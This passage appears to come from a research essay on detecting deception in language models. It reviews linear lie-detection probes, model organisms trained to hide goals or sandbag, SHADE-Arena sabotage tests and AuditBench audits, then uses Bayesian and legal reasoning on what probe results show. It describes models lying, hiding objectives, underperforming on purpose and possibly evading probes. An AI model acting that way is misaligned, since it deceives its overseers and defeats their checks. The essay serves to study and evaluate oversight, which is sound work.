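### A probe trained on instructed lies

Much of the later work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, who rebuilt the probes for *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), report that Goldowsky-Dill's team gave a model true scientific statements with instructions to behave either honestly or dishonestly, then trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. For another version, the team used short role-play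 scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

The tests involved more elaborate deceptions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one scenario in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If the model breaks company policy by trading on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can admit this or lie.

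Researchers usually summarise such tests with the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest response. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a probe has to choose one. Suppose a test contains 1,000 honest responses, of which 20 score higher than every lie and 980 score lower. Each lie outranks 98 percent of the honest responses, so the AUROC is 0.98. If the user tolerates 20 false alarms, the probe can catch every lie. If the user tolerates only 10, the probe catches no lies, because the threshold has to be above some of those 20 responses and therefore above every lie.

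Real probes can behave similarly. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the transcripts containing falsification when the researchers set the threshold to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when they set it to flag 1 percent. The experiment also raises a question of fit, because a Gemini agent produced the transcripts but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. The result supports using a second model to monitor an agent's transcripts, but it provides very little evidence about what happens inside Gemini.

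According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the headline result for the Goldowsky-Dill probe was a detection rate of at least 96 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. When the three researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, replicated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 percent. The original threshold was presumably too low, so the probe had been flagging more than 1 percent of honest responses. Peer review and a known error rate are both among Blackmun's factors, and this study had passed peer review at a major machine-learning conference with an incorrect error rate. Outsiders could find the mistake because the original team had published its code.

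With the corrected figure, a gatekeeper could admit the study as evidence that the probe catches nearly three-quarters of deceptive responses in scenarios like these while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But a developer could not use it to claim that a released model does not deceive its operators, because the researchers' prompts had set up the lies.

### Whether the test cases are lies

Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on the probe, and his Google DeepMind colleagues Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda later argued that the field lacks examples it can confidently label. They were interested in strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the player expects a particular opponent to believe. If researchers train a model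 to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, the three think the model has probably learned something closer to the opossum's reflex.

Role-play makes it harder to label a model's replies as honest or dishonest. In one item from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whose President asks whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene in which the agent hides his fear and assures the President that all is well. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction exercise. When asked who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. A prompt can also change what a model believes. Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival model, and kept to that identity under ordinary questioning, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

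Smith and colleagues worked mainly from conceptual arguments and small case studies of Google's own models. They concede that asking a model whether a prompt is realistic makes it more likely to doubt that it is. Their evidence is enough to show that many labels in existing test sets are open to dispute. They conclude that nobody can yet test whether probes work on strategic deception, not that probes will fail.

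Researchers can avoid part of the problem by looking for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Liars' Bench*, a collection of several kinds of lie by open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They found that earlier detectors had a balanced accuracy near chance in many settings, according to Cooney and colleagues. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest responses it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

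In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran their own probes on four subsets of Liars' Bench, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. For each subset, the table compares a linear probe trained on other lies with one trained on half of the subset and tested on the other half.

| Subset | The lie | AUROC, trained on other lies | AUROC, trained on the same subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model follows an instruction to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
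| Gender Secret | The model has learned the user's gender but denies knowing it | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a dangerous context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column is an optimistic upper bound, because those probes were trained on the same kind of lie they had to detect and read the model's activations on a follow-up question. These results suggest that the activations contain a usable signal that probes trained on other kinds of lies often miss. A developer who does not know how a model might lie cannot train a probe on the right kind of lie.

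Detection rates alone can hide this failure. With activations from an earlier layer, the linear probe flagged 96 percent of the Harm-Pressure Choice lies, but its AUROC was only 0.64. For both figures to be correct, the probe must also have flagged at least about a third of the honest answers.

Some of these low scores may reflect bad labels. In an earlier version of the Harm-Pressure data, Smith and colleagues found that the model Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then immediately told the user that it was trying to disrupt the request, which is hardly an attempt to deceive. *Liars' Bench* is sound evidence that a probe validated on one kind of lie may not work on another, but it does not show that lying is undetectable.

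### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels for testing lie detectors. Many existing model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, might have learned to say false things without believing otherwise, in which case there is no lie to detect. The team therefore trained 13 model organisms whose beliefs showed in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. One believed that the user was a woman. It chose feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence about the user into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

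They compared these trained liars with models they had prompted to lie. On prompted lies, across 31 models, all four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable models. On the 13 trained liars, a probe like Goldowsky-Dill's and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities both fell to about chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.52. A new probe that reads the model's activations after the question "Did you lie?" scored 0.65. A second model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the team had chosen trained liars whose beliefs were readable in the chain of thought.

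The researchers distinguished two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one useful auditing tool among several, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. Under the strong hope, it supports the kind of statement a safety argument would rely on, such as "the model does not believe it has this goal, with probability of at least 95 percent". They judged the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach for current methods. They had not tested detectors against models under training pressure to defeat them, and considered such tests an important next step.

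### What else a probe may be detecting

A probe can separate lies from honest answers in a test by detecting something that merely accompanies lying in that test. Von Klinski's team checked eight earlier probes for this problem. They had three models (Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Gemma) play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses.

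On Llama, most of the earlier probes separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true one followed a prompt for a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the team removed this clue by placing both answers after the character's prompt, the AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-trained probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, which is worse than guessing, and that of the version trained on role-play fell from 0.941 to 0.819.

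One explanation is that the probes had partly learned to detect failure to follow instructions. The team asked the model questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They then supplied either the right answer in the wrong brackets or a wrong answer in the right ones. The instruction-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually treated the correct answer in the wrong brackets as the lie. Nearly all the other earlier probes also did worse than chance.

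Von Klinski's team trained a new probe on data that included cases where the model had to disobey an instruction to tell the truth. It scored 0.976 with the characters' prompts and 1.000 on the test with brackets. The team notes that the perfect score is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove that confusion, and they expect other confusions to remain. Their conversations had a single turn, and their largest model had 70 billion parameters. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, even when the character would believe it. Someone who judged the character by its own beliefs would not call all of these results failures.

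*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) includes a control in which the inserted responses stated no value, so whether the model was lying could not vary. The probes still separated the cases by the instruction the model had received. A high AUROC in such an experiment can therefore come entirely from the instruction.

Broader training data helps with at least some of these failures. In Kumar (2026), *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probes for the Gemma 3 models failed on unfamiliar writing styles after standard training, but training on more styles raised their mean AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98. This is admissible evidence that the probes can work on new styles, but a new style is a smaller change than a new motive for lying.

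### The stronger probes of 2026

The best probe results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), who took this remedy much further in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood recognisable from the conversation or from well-known facts. They trained probes that read several layers and many words at once, and the most complex of these is itself a small neural network.

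They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces where an AI agent carries out an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested, supplied the answers "Yes" and "No", and compared the probe's score for each. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was much larger at a false positive rate of 1 percent. On the agent where the gap was widest, one probe's detection rate for side-task steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor built on the large model Kimi K3.

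The researchers set each threshold using the same runs on which they measured detection, so detection rates may be somewhat lower on new runs. The comparison is still fair because they treated probes and monitors alike. The result would pass a screen as evidence that probes can match or beat much more expensive monitors at catching instructed sabotage. Because the researchers told the agents to pursue the side task, it does not establish whether probes would catch an agent that decided on sabotage by itself.

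Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from the *Did you lie?* work. AUROCs ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the models, which is more encouraging than the results of four months earlier. Two others scored 0.81 and 0.83, and a model trained to underperform at mathematics scored 0.63. However, the team gives evidence that this last model may not believe it has that goal in the test context.

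A simpler method did about as well as the probes. It compared how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it had told the truth, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the researchers' most complex probe. The researchers kept only lies that a reader could recognise from the chain of thought. The probe was not given that reasoning, but the test did not measure whether it could detect lies that leave no trace there.

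The eighth organism, built for this study, steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and denies having this goal. It behaves normally towards free-tier users. At a threshold that allowed 2 percent false positives, the probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials made to enterprise customers but only 2 percent of those made to free-tier users, no more than it flagged among honest answers. The researchers suggest that the persona free-tier users meet may in effect "believe" that it has no such goal. An auditor who tested the model only as a free-tier user would therefore get a clean result despite the hidden goal, even though the probe works well on the same model with enterprise customers.

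The team strongly recommends probes for monitoring risky models after release, when a harmful persona may become active and the probe can detect it as it acts. They warn that in an audit before release, a probe may find nothing if that persona is inactive at the time.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers in the probe studies decide in advance what to look for, while an auditor has the harder task of discovering what is wrong with a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features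 that people can try to interpret.

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 30 and 95 percent. Testing more teams would narrow that range, but only for one flaw in one model. A reviewer could accept that skilled people with these tools can find this objective in this model, but would need evidence about other flaws to accept that such an audit would find whatever is wrong with another model.

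For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training recipes for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Most of the models rarely disclose their behaviour when asked. An AI agent replaced the human auditors, so the researchers could repeat each audit 16 times with different tools. The agent ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

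With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had another AI write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent without using the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped on some models. On one version of a model biased against AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, though other tools did better. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse on average with interpretability tools. Steering the target model's activations towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3 percent, partly because the model began to admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent pursued them.

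In the 2026 benchmark, success depended heavily on the behaviour, the tool and how the researchers planted the flaw. This is less encouraging than the 2025 audit, which suggested that good tools would usually find a hidden objective. Averaged across tools, the benchmark's agent succeeded on 51.3 percent of runs with the easiest kind of training and 22.2 percent with the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that they used one base model for their main results, and that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than flaws that emerge by themselves.

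### From planted flaws to unknown ones

A detection rate is the share of a model's flaws that an audit finds. Researchers can calculate it when they planted the flaws themselves, but auditors of an ordinary model can't, because they don't know how many flaws it has.

Planted flaws can still be informative if they are as easy to find as the real ones. Suppose a publisher inserts 20 mistakes into a manuscript, and a proofreader finds 18 of them along with 9 that the author made. If both kinds are equally easy to spot, the proofreader catches about 90 percent of each, so the author made about 10 mistakes and one remains. But if the publisher inserted misspellings while the author got dates wrong, the proofreader might find the same 18 planted mistakes but only 30 percent of the author's, which would mean the author made about 30 and 21 remain.

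*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same flaw is equally easy to find when it is trained into a model in different ways. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each model showed its quirk about equally often. One tool they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator using it identified the right quirk 41.1 percent of the time in models that had learned the quirk from training data, and 16.3 percent of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's outputs. The rate averaged 10.8 percent when the quirk was blended into the model's ordinary preference training, which is closer to how a flaw might arise by accident.

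These models had only about a billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues call for a replication with larger models and more dangerous behaviours. Their best results also generally required comparing the model with a version without the quirk, which auditors of a real system often lack. The study is still strong evidence that an audit's success rate on one set of planted flaws does not carry over to another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also evaluates tools on planted behaviours, says it is unclear whether the gains transfer to natural ones.

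The audits also differ from real ones in what the auditor expects. The *AuditBench* agent knew it was looking for a planted behaviour, and every target had one. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model. It also did not penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses out of ten. A real auditor does not know how many flaws a model has, if any, and has to decide when to stop looking.

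A lie detector's success rate on planted lies may not be an upper limit on its success rate on natural ones. Some planted liars may hold no belief that contradicts what they say, so a detector could fail on them and still work on a real liar. The test could also overstate how well a detector works. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can confirm a planted belief only if it shows in some setting, so a lie that leaves no detectable trace anywhere can never enter the test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the wider field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also consider it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

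Testing on flaws that nobody planted would remove some of these doubts. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on models developed in China, which sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. On all but the smallest model, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 at separating clearly deceptive answers from clearly truthful ones. The researchers had not trained the models to make these statements, so the result is better evidence about natural falsehoods than any model organism can provide. But they knew about the flaw beforehand and chose 90 questions likely to expose it, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw could not do. They also left out the answers that were hard to classify.

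## How much should one reliable result change belief that a model is safe?

Suppose a reviewer has admitted the earlier result, in which a developer's deception probe flagged nothing. How much this should change the reviewer's mind depends on how likely the probe was to flag nothing if the model is deceptive, and how likely it was to flag nothing if the model is honest.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the model deceives its operators. If a probe is equally likely to find no sign of deception whether or not the model is deceptive, the ratio for that finding is 1 and it has no weight. A result with a ratio below 1 is evidence against deception, and one with a ratio above 1 is evidence for it.

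Bayes' rule shows how to use the ratio:

odds after the result = likelihood ratio × odds before the result

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with laying the groundwork in 1977 for treating forensic evidence in terms of odds.

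### A probe that certainly works

Suppose the reviewer thinks, before seeing the result, that there is a 10 percent chance the model is deceptive. Suppose also that the probe flags 95 percent of deceptive models and 1 percent of honest ones. The 10 percent prior is only an illustration, and the two rates are generous round numbers, close to the Goldowsky-Dill probe's headline result before other researchers corrected it.

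A silent result has a probability of 0.05 if the model is deceptive and 0.99 if it is honest. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.051. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 0.051 gives posterior odds of about 0.0056, or a probability of about 0.56 percent that the model is deceptive.

In whole numbers, 1,000 models like this one would include 100 deceptive models and 900 honest ones. The probe does not flag 5 of the deceptive models and 891 of the honest ones, so 5 of the 896 unflagged models are deceptive.

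If the probe raises an alarm instead, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.01, or 95, and the probability of deception rises from 10 percent to about 91 percent. A reviewer who started at 0.1 percent would end at only about 9 percent after the same alarm. The alarm has the same weight for both reviewers, since it multiplies their odds by 95, but it may be enough for a decision in only one case.

### Adding doubt about the method

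So far the calculation has assumed that the probe works on this model as well as it did in the developer's tests. Let p be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, assume the probe fires 1 percent of the time whether or not the model is deceptive, so its results carry no information.

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann used a similar model in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* to study how far scientists should trust a doubtful instrument. Their instrument is either fully reliable or no better than a randomizer that gives positive reports at a fixed rate, and the scientist does not know which.

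With p = 0.6, the chance that the probe is silent on a deceptive model is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.99, or 0.426. The chance that it is silent on an honest model is still 0.99, because a working probe and a broken one are both silent on 99 percent of honest models. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.43, and it lowers the probability of deception only from 10 percent to about 4.6 percent. An alarm still has a likelihood ratio of 57.4 and raises the probability to about 86 percent.

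| Probability that the probe works (p) | Probability of deception after silence | Probability of deception after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 1.6% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 4.6% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 54% |

The same method can therefore provide strong evidence of danger but weak evidence of safety. For example, if a smoke detector that may have a dead battery goes off, the battery evidently works and there is probably a fire, but if it stays quiet, there may be no fire or the battery may be dead.

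An alarm from the probe is partly evidence that the probe works, because a broken one would rarely produce it. With these numbers, an alarm raises the probability that the probe works from 60 percent to 94 percent. If there is no alarm, the probability falls slightly, to 58 percent. Bovens and Hartmann found the same effect with repeated tests, where a run of positive reports is a good reason to trust an instrument if an unreliable one would seldom give them.

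Alan Turing defined the weight of evidence as the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018, *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*). On that scale, lowering p from 1 to 0.6 reduces the weight of an alarm by about a tenth, from 1.98 to 1.76, and shrinks the weight of silence by nearly three-quarters, from −1.30 to −0.37.

### The most that silence can show

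A better probe would not solve this problem. Suppose a working probe flags every deceptive model. A deceptive model can then go unflagged only if the probe is broken, which has probability 1 − p, and a broken probe fails to flag a model 99 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is (1 − p) × 0.99/0.99, or 1 − p.

If the probe is barely more likely than not to work, 1 − p is just under one half, so a silent result can at best about halve the odds of deception, which would lower a probability of 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. Running the same probe on more tests does not remove this limit. If the probe works, each new silent result makes deception less likely, but if it is broken, it will be silent on the new tests for the same reason as on the old ones. With p = 0.6, no number of silent results from this probe can lower that 10 percent probability below about 4.3 percent.

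Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 0.1 percent chance that the model is deceptive. The odds of deception must then fall from 1:9 to 1:999, which takes a likelihood ratio of 1/111. Even with perfect detection, the probability p that the probe works must be at least 110/111, or about 0.991. If the probe detects only 95 percent of deceptive models, a single silent result cannot meet the target. Even if the probe certainly works, that result lowers the probability of deception only to 0.56 percent.

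Current detectors catch far fewer than 95 percent of varied lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them on the Liars' Bench collection, setting each threshold to flag 1 percent of a dataset's honest answers. The highest share of lies that any detector caught on any of the four models was 47 percent. If a probe caught 47 percent of deceptive models and was certain to work, a negative result would lower a 10 percent probability of deception to about 5.6 percent. The 95 percent probe achieves about the same reduction when it has only an even chance of working.

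### A court's finding is not a value of p

A reliability screen seems to show only that p is above one half, because a judge who admits an expert has found it more likely than not that the method is reliable and fits the dispute. The ruling is the same whether the judge is 51 percent sure or 99 percent sure. With perfect detection, finding nothing lowers a prior of 10 percent to about 5.2 percent if p is 51 percent, and to about 0.11 percent if p is 99 percent.

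The probability p that all three requirements are met can be below one half, since a judge who is 70 percent sure of each may be only 34 percent sure of all three. At that value of p, a negative result can at most lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 10 percent to about 6.8 percent.

The value of p also depends on the kind of lie. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best scored only 0.722 on two unfamiliar datasets pooled. Four of the probes scored above 0.95 on one of these datasets, AI Liar, where, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the instructions differed. On the other, a set of role-play scenarios where the deception was in the answer itself, none scored above 0.706. The researchers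 suggest that model size may partly explain the low role-play scores, since an earlier probe scored 0.964 on the same scenarios with a much larger model.

Some evidence supports higher values too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly, on average, in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. A probe built on the Qwen model also detected deception in two other model families. These results should make a reviewer more confident that a probe will still work when users write in another language, although researchers had prompted these lies too.

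### How a broken probe behaves

The calculation assumes for simplicity that a broken probe fires 1 percent of the time whether or not the model is lying, but real failures vary. Al Zami and colleagues tested a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using the Liars' Bench dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The probe generally scored the lies higher than the honest answers, but at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary answers, it flagged none of the lies. Replacing 1 percent with zero hardly changes the result when the probe does not fire.

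Other detectors fail by firing too often. The same team built one from role-played characters who deny what they know, and it flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether or not the denial was true. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticised Bovens and Hartmann's model for treating unreliable sources as randomizers. Even if a broken probe does fire at random, a higher firing rate weakens the evidence from an alarm. If p is 0.6 and a broken probe fires on 20 percent of models, honest or deceptive, an alarm raises a 10 percent probability of deception to only about 46 percent, instead of 86 percent. Silence becomes slightly more informative, lowering the 10 percent to about 4.1 percent, because a broken probe is less likely to be silent.

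An alarm is therefore strong evidence only if the probe's false positive rate is also low in the new setting. A developer can check this rate more easily than the detection rate, because the check requires only ordinary responses that people are confident are honest.

### From responses to models

The 95 percent and 1 percent in the worked example are rates for whole models, but researchers usually measure rates for single responses. Treating one as the other can produce absurd results.

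Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1 percent of honest responses and the developer runs it on 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, it should raise about ten false alarms, and the chance that it raises none is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the developer reports no alarms, the most likely explanation is that the threshold is much stricter than the stated rate implies, or that the responses are so similar that they amount to only a few independent tests.

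To keep the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 responses at 1 percent, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 per response. Measuring a rate that low takes several hundred thousand honest responses. Reaching it would also require a stricter threshold, which would miss more lies, as happened with the AgentDecept probe.

The developer could instead count the flags. If the probe catches 95 percent of individual lies, a model that lies in 50 of 1,000 responses would produce about 57 flags, against about 10 for an honest model. The reviewer could easily tell those two apart, but could not reliably tell an honest model from one that lies once, which would produce about 11. The share of deceptive models that the probe catches therefore depends on how often they lie, which a test on single responses does not measure.

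A deceptive model might not lie during the tests at all. The Bird Labs model in the previous section behaved normally with free-tier users, so there was nothing wrong for a probe to find in those conversations. If s is the chance that a deceptive model lies somewhere in the tests, the lowest possible likelihood ratio for silence is 1 − p × s. With p = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the ratio is 0.7, and a 10 percent probability of deception falls only to about 7.2 percent.

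### When deception makes the probe fail

The worked example also assumes that the probe is equally likely to work on deceptive and honest models. Bovens and Hartmann assume the same of their instrument and call this plausible as long as the reasons for trusting the instrument do not depend on whether the hypothesis is true.

That condition is doubtful for deception. Smith and colleagues point out that a strategically deceptive model that understands its situation might try to subvert the methods people use to detect deception. An honest model has no such motive. Even without planning to evade detection, a model could learn to lie in ways a probe misses if developers penalise the outputs the probe flags during training.

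When the probe is silent, p should be the probability that the probe works if the model is deceptive, because silence is 99 percent likely from an honest model whether or not the probe works. Suppose a reviewer still puts the overall chance that the probe works at 60 percent, but puts it at about 64 percent if the model is honest and 20 percent if it is deceptive. The probability of deception then falls from 10 percent to only about 8.3 percent if the probe is silent, and rises to about 69 percent if the probe raises an alarm.

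The tests that could raise the 20 percent use models that have both a reason and an opportunity to evade the probe. Testing the probe on additional honest models cannot raise it.

### Flawed arguments for very small risks

The same reasoning applies to any argument that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argued that the figure is really the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and that a reader must also allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

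P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million risk of catastrophe, which is about a thousand times the report's estimate and makes up nearly all of the overall risk.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. Because papers can have serious flaws without being retracted, Ord and colleagues treat this rate as a minimum. They also discuss a particle accelerator called RHIC. Before it began operating, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below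 2 in a billion per year. After it had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument relied on Earth's survival so far, even though any observers would find that their planet had survived, however common such disasters were. The corrected estimate was even lower, so the conclusion held, but the original argument for it was flawed.

The formula also accounts for the 4.6 percent in the probe example. After a silent result, the probe has a 58 percent chance of being one that works, in which case the probability of deception is 0.56 percent, and a 42 percent chance of being one that doesn't, in which case the probability is still 10 percent. The possibility that the probe doesn't work contributes over nine-tenths of the remaining risk. Improving the detection rate from 95 percent to 99 percent would therefore help very little, while better evidence that the probe works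 on this kind of model could help a lot.

Ord and colleagues recommend estimating the chance of a flaw by looking separately at an argument's theory, model and calculations. For a probe, the theory might be that lying leaves a readable trace in the activations. The model is the assumption that the lies in the training data resemble the ones this system would tell. The calculations include the code that sets the threshold, where the Goldowsky-Dill team made its error. If a reviewer gives the three parts probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95 of holding, each assuming that the earlier parts hold, multiplying them gives a p of about 0.6.

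One objection is that extra uncertainty could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. This reply is weaker for the probe, because the probability after the probe detects nothing is not nearly so small. But it isn't needed there, because if the probe carries no information, the reviewer goes back to the original 10 percent.

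### Are these probabilities too subjective to use?

A more serious objection is that nobody knows the numbers. The 10 percent is not based on statistics, because no one has counted how many released models deceive their operators. The value of p is a judgement about a situation that researchers have not been able to test. A developer could choose 0.99 and a critic 0.2, and neither could prove the other wrong. Putting such guesses into a formula may only make them look scientific. Ord and colleagues concede that the terms in their formula are very hard to estimate, and that people have "very little idea" how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument failed.

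Statisticians have had a similar dispute about forensic evidence. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) called the likelihood ratio "subjective and personal" and argued that a juror should not simply adopt an expert's. Part of the difficulty is that a claim such as "the defendant is guilty" covers many possible stories, and the ratio depends on how likely the juror thinks each one is. "The model is deceptive" is just as broad, covering models that lie in the way the probe's training examples did and models that lie in ways nobody has studied. A reviewer's p largely reflects how likely they consider each kind. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) adds that people new to the method are very unlikely to realise they should form their own ratio for what an expert tells them.

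Gittelson and colleagues replied that nobody recommends giving jurors a ratio to adopt without question. They hold that even a purely qualitative expert opinion should rest on the same two questions: how probable is the evidence if the claim is true, and how probable is it if the claim is false? They add that the order of magnitude usually matters, not the decimals. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the wider complaint by comparing AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials when they warned against the launch. When people cannot avoid a choice, they have to work with rough and contested probabilities.

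That is a good reason to use rough numbers, but it doesn't make any particular number right. Lund and Iyer suggest the more careful practice of showing how the likelihood ratio changes under different reasonable assumptions. In the probe example, values of p from 0.3 to 0.9 give ratios for silence from about 0.72 down to 0.15. If the prior can also be anywhere from 1 to 30 percent, the final probability ranges from about 0.15 percent to 23 percent. The objection therefore affects the final probability more than the weight of the result. A reviewer can have some confidence that silence is modest evidence of safety and still be very unsure how safe the model is.

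None of those assumptions brings the probability down to 0.1 percent, so a developer who claims that figure based on the probe alone has to defend a value of p or a prior outside the assumed range.

Starting from 10 percent, the developer would need perfect detection and the p of 110/111 calculated earlier. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify 110/111 by this rule, the developer would have to show that the probe had worked in 109 comparable settings without a failure. Liars' Bench has seven datasets, and the Llama probe flagged no lies on one of them.

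## Can several weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case?

A developer who cannot get the probability of deception down to 0.1 percent with one probe will probably offer other evidence, such as a second probe, an audit, or tests of the model's behaviour. Each item may be weak by itself, but that is no reason to exclude it. Rule 401 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011) requires only that an item make some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The drafters' notes quote a textbook's remark that "A brick is not a wall" and call any stricter test "unworkable and unrealistic."

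The notes mention a person accused of a fatal shooting who had bought a revolver shortly beforehand. Most people who buy revolvers never shoot anyone, so the purchase is far from proving guilt, but it makes guilt more likely. The drafters added that their wording avoids confusing admissibility with sufficiency.

The principle is harder to apply to experts. A chemist who reports one measurement offers a single piece of evidence, but an expert who testifies that a chemical can cause cancer offers a conclusion drawn from many pieces. Under Rule 702, the judge must decide whether the expert has good enough grounds for that conclusion, and courts disagree about whether to examine the supporting studies one at a time or together.

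### Studies examined one at a time

In *General Electric v. Joiner*, the PCB case described earlier, the experts never claimed that any single study proved their conclusion. One of them, Daniel Teitelbaum, testified that no study by itself could answer a patient's question about cancer risk, and that he had to "put them all together" in his mind. The trial judge nevertheless went through the studies one by one and found each inadequate.

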